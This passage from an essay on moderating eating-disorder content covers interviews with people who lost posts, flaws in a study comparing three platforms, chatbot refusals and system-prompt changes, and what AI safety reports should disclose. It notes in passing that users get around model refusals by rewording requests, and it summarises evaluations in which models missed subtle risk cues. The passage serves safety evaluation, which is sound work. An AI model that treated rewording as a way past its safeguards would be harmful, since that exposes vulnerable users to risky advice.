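Stricter content removal also harms some people. For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (2020), Feuston, Taylor and Piper interviewed 20 adults with current or past eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or whole communities to moderation. They also spent two years observing how people with mental illness used social media.

One woman, whom the researchers call Grace, used Instagram to write about regaining weight. Instagram removed a photo of her because she looked too thin, and she felt "unworthy to be seen". Another, Andrea, had reread her old posts during recovery to see how much her obsessive thoughts had declined. Most participants kept no copies, so they permanently lost any posts that a platform deleted.

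Closing a group also removes the help its members gave each other. In November 2018 Reddit banned several pro-eating-disorder communities. It also banned the one where Feldhege and colleagues recorded members losing weight. Andrea, a former member of one of these groups, missed the advice members had written for bad days, such as what to do when you feel unable to eat. Another former member wrote that they had been trying to recover and now felt an urge to return to disordered behaviour. The same closure may have protected members who were losing weight and hurt members who were getting better.

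Softer measures had drawbacks too. Reddit can "quarantine" a community, which puts a warning screen in front of it and keeps it out of search. A moderator named Morgan said that after Reddit quarantined her group, new subscriptions stopped almost completely and members became afraid to speak.

Feuston and colleagues recruited only people who had experienced moderation, so the interviews can't show how common these losses are or how many other people benefited from the removals. They do show which losses an evaluation should count. A platform that reports only the number of harmful posts removed would count the removal of Grace's photo as a success.

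### Comparing three platforms

The main evidence for stricter moderation is *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, by Lerman and four colleagues. The version published in July 2025 compares 2.6 million tweets, about 178,000 Reddit submissions and about 14,000 TikTok videos. The researchers link Twitter's weaker moderation to openly pro-anorexia material and toxic echo chambers, and they link stricter moderation on Reddit and TikTok to recovery-oriented discussions there.

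Their explanation is plausible, but a comparison of three platforms can't isolate the effect of moderation. Twitter also differed from the other two in its users, features and ranking algorithm, any of which could explain the result. If moderation made no difference and each platform were equally likely to look worst, the least moderated one would still look worst one time in three.

The data also differ in ways that affect the comparison:

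- The tweets cover six months from October 2022, the Reddit posts nearly five years and the TikTok videos more than six.
- The Reddit data begin in January 2019, just after the bans. They describe what was left on Reddit, while some former members had moved to other sites.
- On Twitter, the researchers mapped which users retweeted each other. On Reddit, they mapped which forums mentioned each other, and they had chosen more than half of their 54 starting forums because of such mentions. This alone would make Reddit look better connected.
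- They had no map of TikTok users at all, so they couldn't tell whether echo chambers existed there. They also analysed the text that accompanied the videos and not the videos themselves.

Some TikTok videos about recovery had misspelled tags, perhaps because their makers were trying to avoid moderation. A misspelled tag is therefore not a reliable sign of harmful content.

A study of one platform before and after a change avoids many of these problems, because most of the platform's features stay the same. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) did this with three Reddit communities hostile to women and a separate forum for people trying to leave that movement. After bans, the recovery forum became much more active and gained newcomers, including people from the banned groups. The study found little evidence that quarantines had the same effect. More activity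 in a recovery forum does not show that people recovered, and the result may not carry over to eating disorders, because an ideology is not an illness. Still, it suggests that a platform should check where people go after a restriction, since making a group harder to reach may only leave its members more isolated if they are not given somewhere better to go.

### Changing the model

People can get around a refusal, much as they get around a blocked tag, by rewording the request or taking it elsewhere. The company Mpathic had clinicians design tests of six major models, including a test on eating disorders in which the signs were indirect, such as requests framed as discipline or fitness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. If they have the same weakness with eating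 disorders, refusals will stop the most explicit requests but miss those that are carefully worded.

A model can also withhold one kind of detail and continue the conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic added a section on disordered eating to the standing instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). Under this section, the model should not give precise diet or exercise guidance to users who show signs of disordered eating, even if the aim is to help. A reply without figures also gives forum members less to copy and compete over. The company can rewrite such an instruction in an afternoon, so the step is easy to reverse. But the instruction applies only when the user shows signs of disordered eating, and the woman in the diet example showed none.

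What the model offers in place of the detail also matters. When the diet app MyFitnessPal closed the account of Marie, another of Feuston's participants, it gave her a helpline number, which she took to mean "please go away". A refusal followed by a phone number could have the same effect and send someone back to a forum. A supportive reply would respond to what the person is going through and suggest a next step. Warm replies carry a risk too, since companion chatbots in earlier simulations mostly went wrong by mirroring users' feelings. Developers should therefore test whether supportive replies challenge harmful beliefs and whether people stay in the conversation after receiving such replies.

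Anthropic sorts its single-message tests on suicide and self-harm into clearly risky, harmless and ambiguous requests. The same division would be useful for requests about food, many of which are probably ambiguous. It would show whether a change that made risky conversations safer also made the chatbot unhelpful to someone planning dinner.

Adding warnings to the instructions, as in the sample protocol, takes very little effort, and a developer can drop the new wording if it does no better than the old wording in transmission chains.

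Limits on public custom chatbots could have a larger effect, because one chatbot can reach thousands of people. A platform could let anyone build a chatbot for private use but require a review before it appears in search or passes, say, 500 users. Reviewers should read the chatbot's instructions and sample its replies, because its public description may be misleading. Deleting every chatbot that matches a search term would repeat the mistake with Grace's photo, because the same searches also return supportive ones. A platform that removes a chatbot should give a reason, allow an appeal and let the creator save a copy.

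### Dividing the work

No single organisation can carry out all of these steps. Neumann and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each company involved in an AI product usually sees and controls only the part it manages. Tessa's failure, for example, began with a change by its technology provider.

Developers are best placed to measure how often a model gives risky replies, test whether warnings remain when replies are copied, and notify businesses that use the model before changing it. Platforms should count views, publish how many removals they reverse on appeal, and check whether people leave or just move after a restriction. A company that runs both the model and the platform has to do both jobs.

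Independent researchers should measure norms, behaviour and cause, using data access that only companies and regulators can provide. The researchers should also grade the evidence, because a developer that grades its own evidence has a reason to grade it low.

Regulators can decide in advance what a company must do at each grade, so that each new finding doesn't restart the argument. European law allows for this. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), EU courts have accepted restrictions when studies are inconclusive but real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises. The restrictions must be objective and non-discriminatory.

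Reporting rules are less helpful. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, mostly require companies to report an incident only after harm has occurred. But a developer may see a dangerous reply and never learn what followed. The paper proposes earlier reporting when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the risk and the result. It focuses on dangers such as biological weapons. Only the last condition clearly applies to a meal plan in a forum, so an emergency report for each one would be excessive. A regulator could ask for regular totals instead.

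Orben and Matias also propose public registries where people can report harm from technology. A registry might have exposed Tessa's advice sooner, but it would provide grade 1 evidence at most, because nobody would know how many people had the same experience and didn't report it.

### What a safety report should disclose

Developers already publish some unflattering results. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) shows that Claude Opus 5.5 gave harmless replies to 95.64% of risky single requests about disordered eating through the API, compared with 96.89% for Claude Opus 5. The failure rate therefore rose from 3.11% to 4.36%, or by about 40%. On claude.ai, the difference was within the margin of error. These figures don't cover people who see the replies after someone shares them.

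A safety report should therefore describe the limits of its tests as precisely as it describes the results. It should include:

- which links of the chain the tests covered, and which people they left out, such as those who never used the model
- the smallest harm that each study could have detected
- how often people open shared conversations and use public custom chatbots, with an estimate of the sharing that the company can't see
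- the date of every change to the model or its standing instructions that affects health advice
- the grade of evidence for each suspected group harm, who assigned it, and what the company will do if the grade rises

Some of this is easy. Willison (2026) notes with approval in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic already publishes current and past system prompts for its consumer apps.

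Companies should also stop using "no evidence of harm" both when a large study found no harm and when no one has looked for it. For the chatbot in the diet example, an honest report might read: "We tested 20,000 replies and found two failures. We did not study people who read our model's replies in online groups. If shared replies had doubled the number of newcomers who took up a strict diet, our tests would not have detected it."
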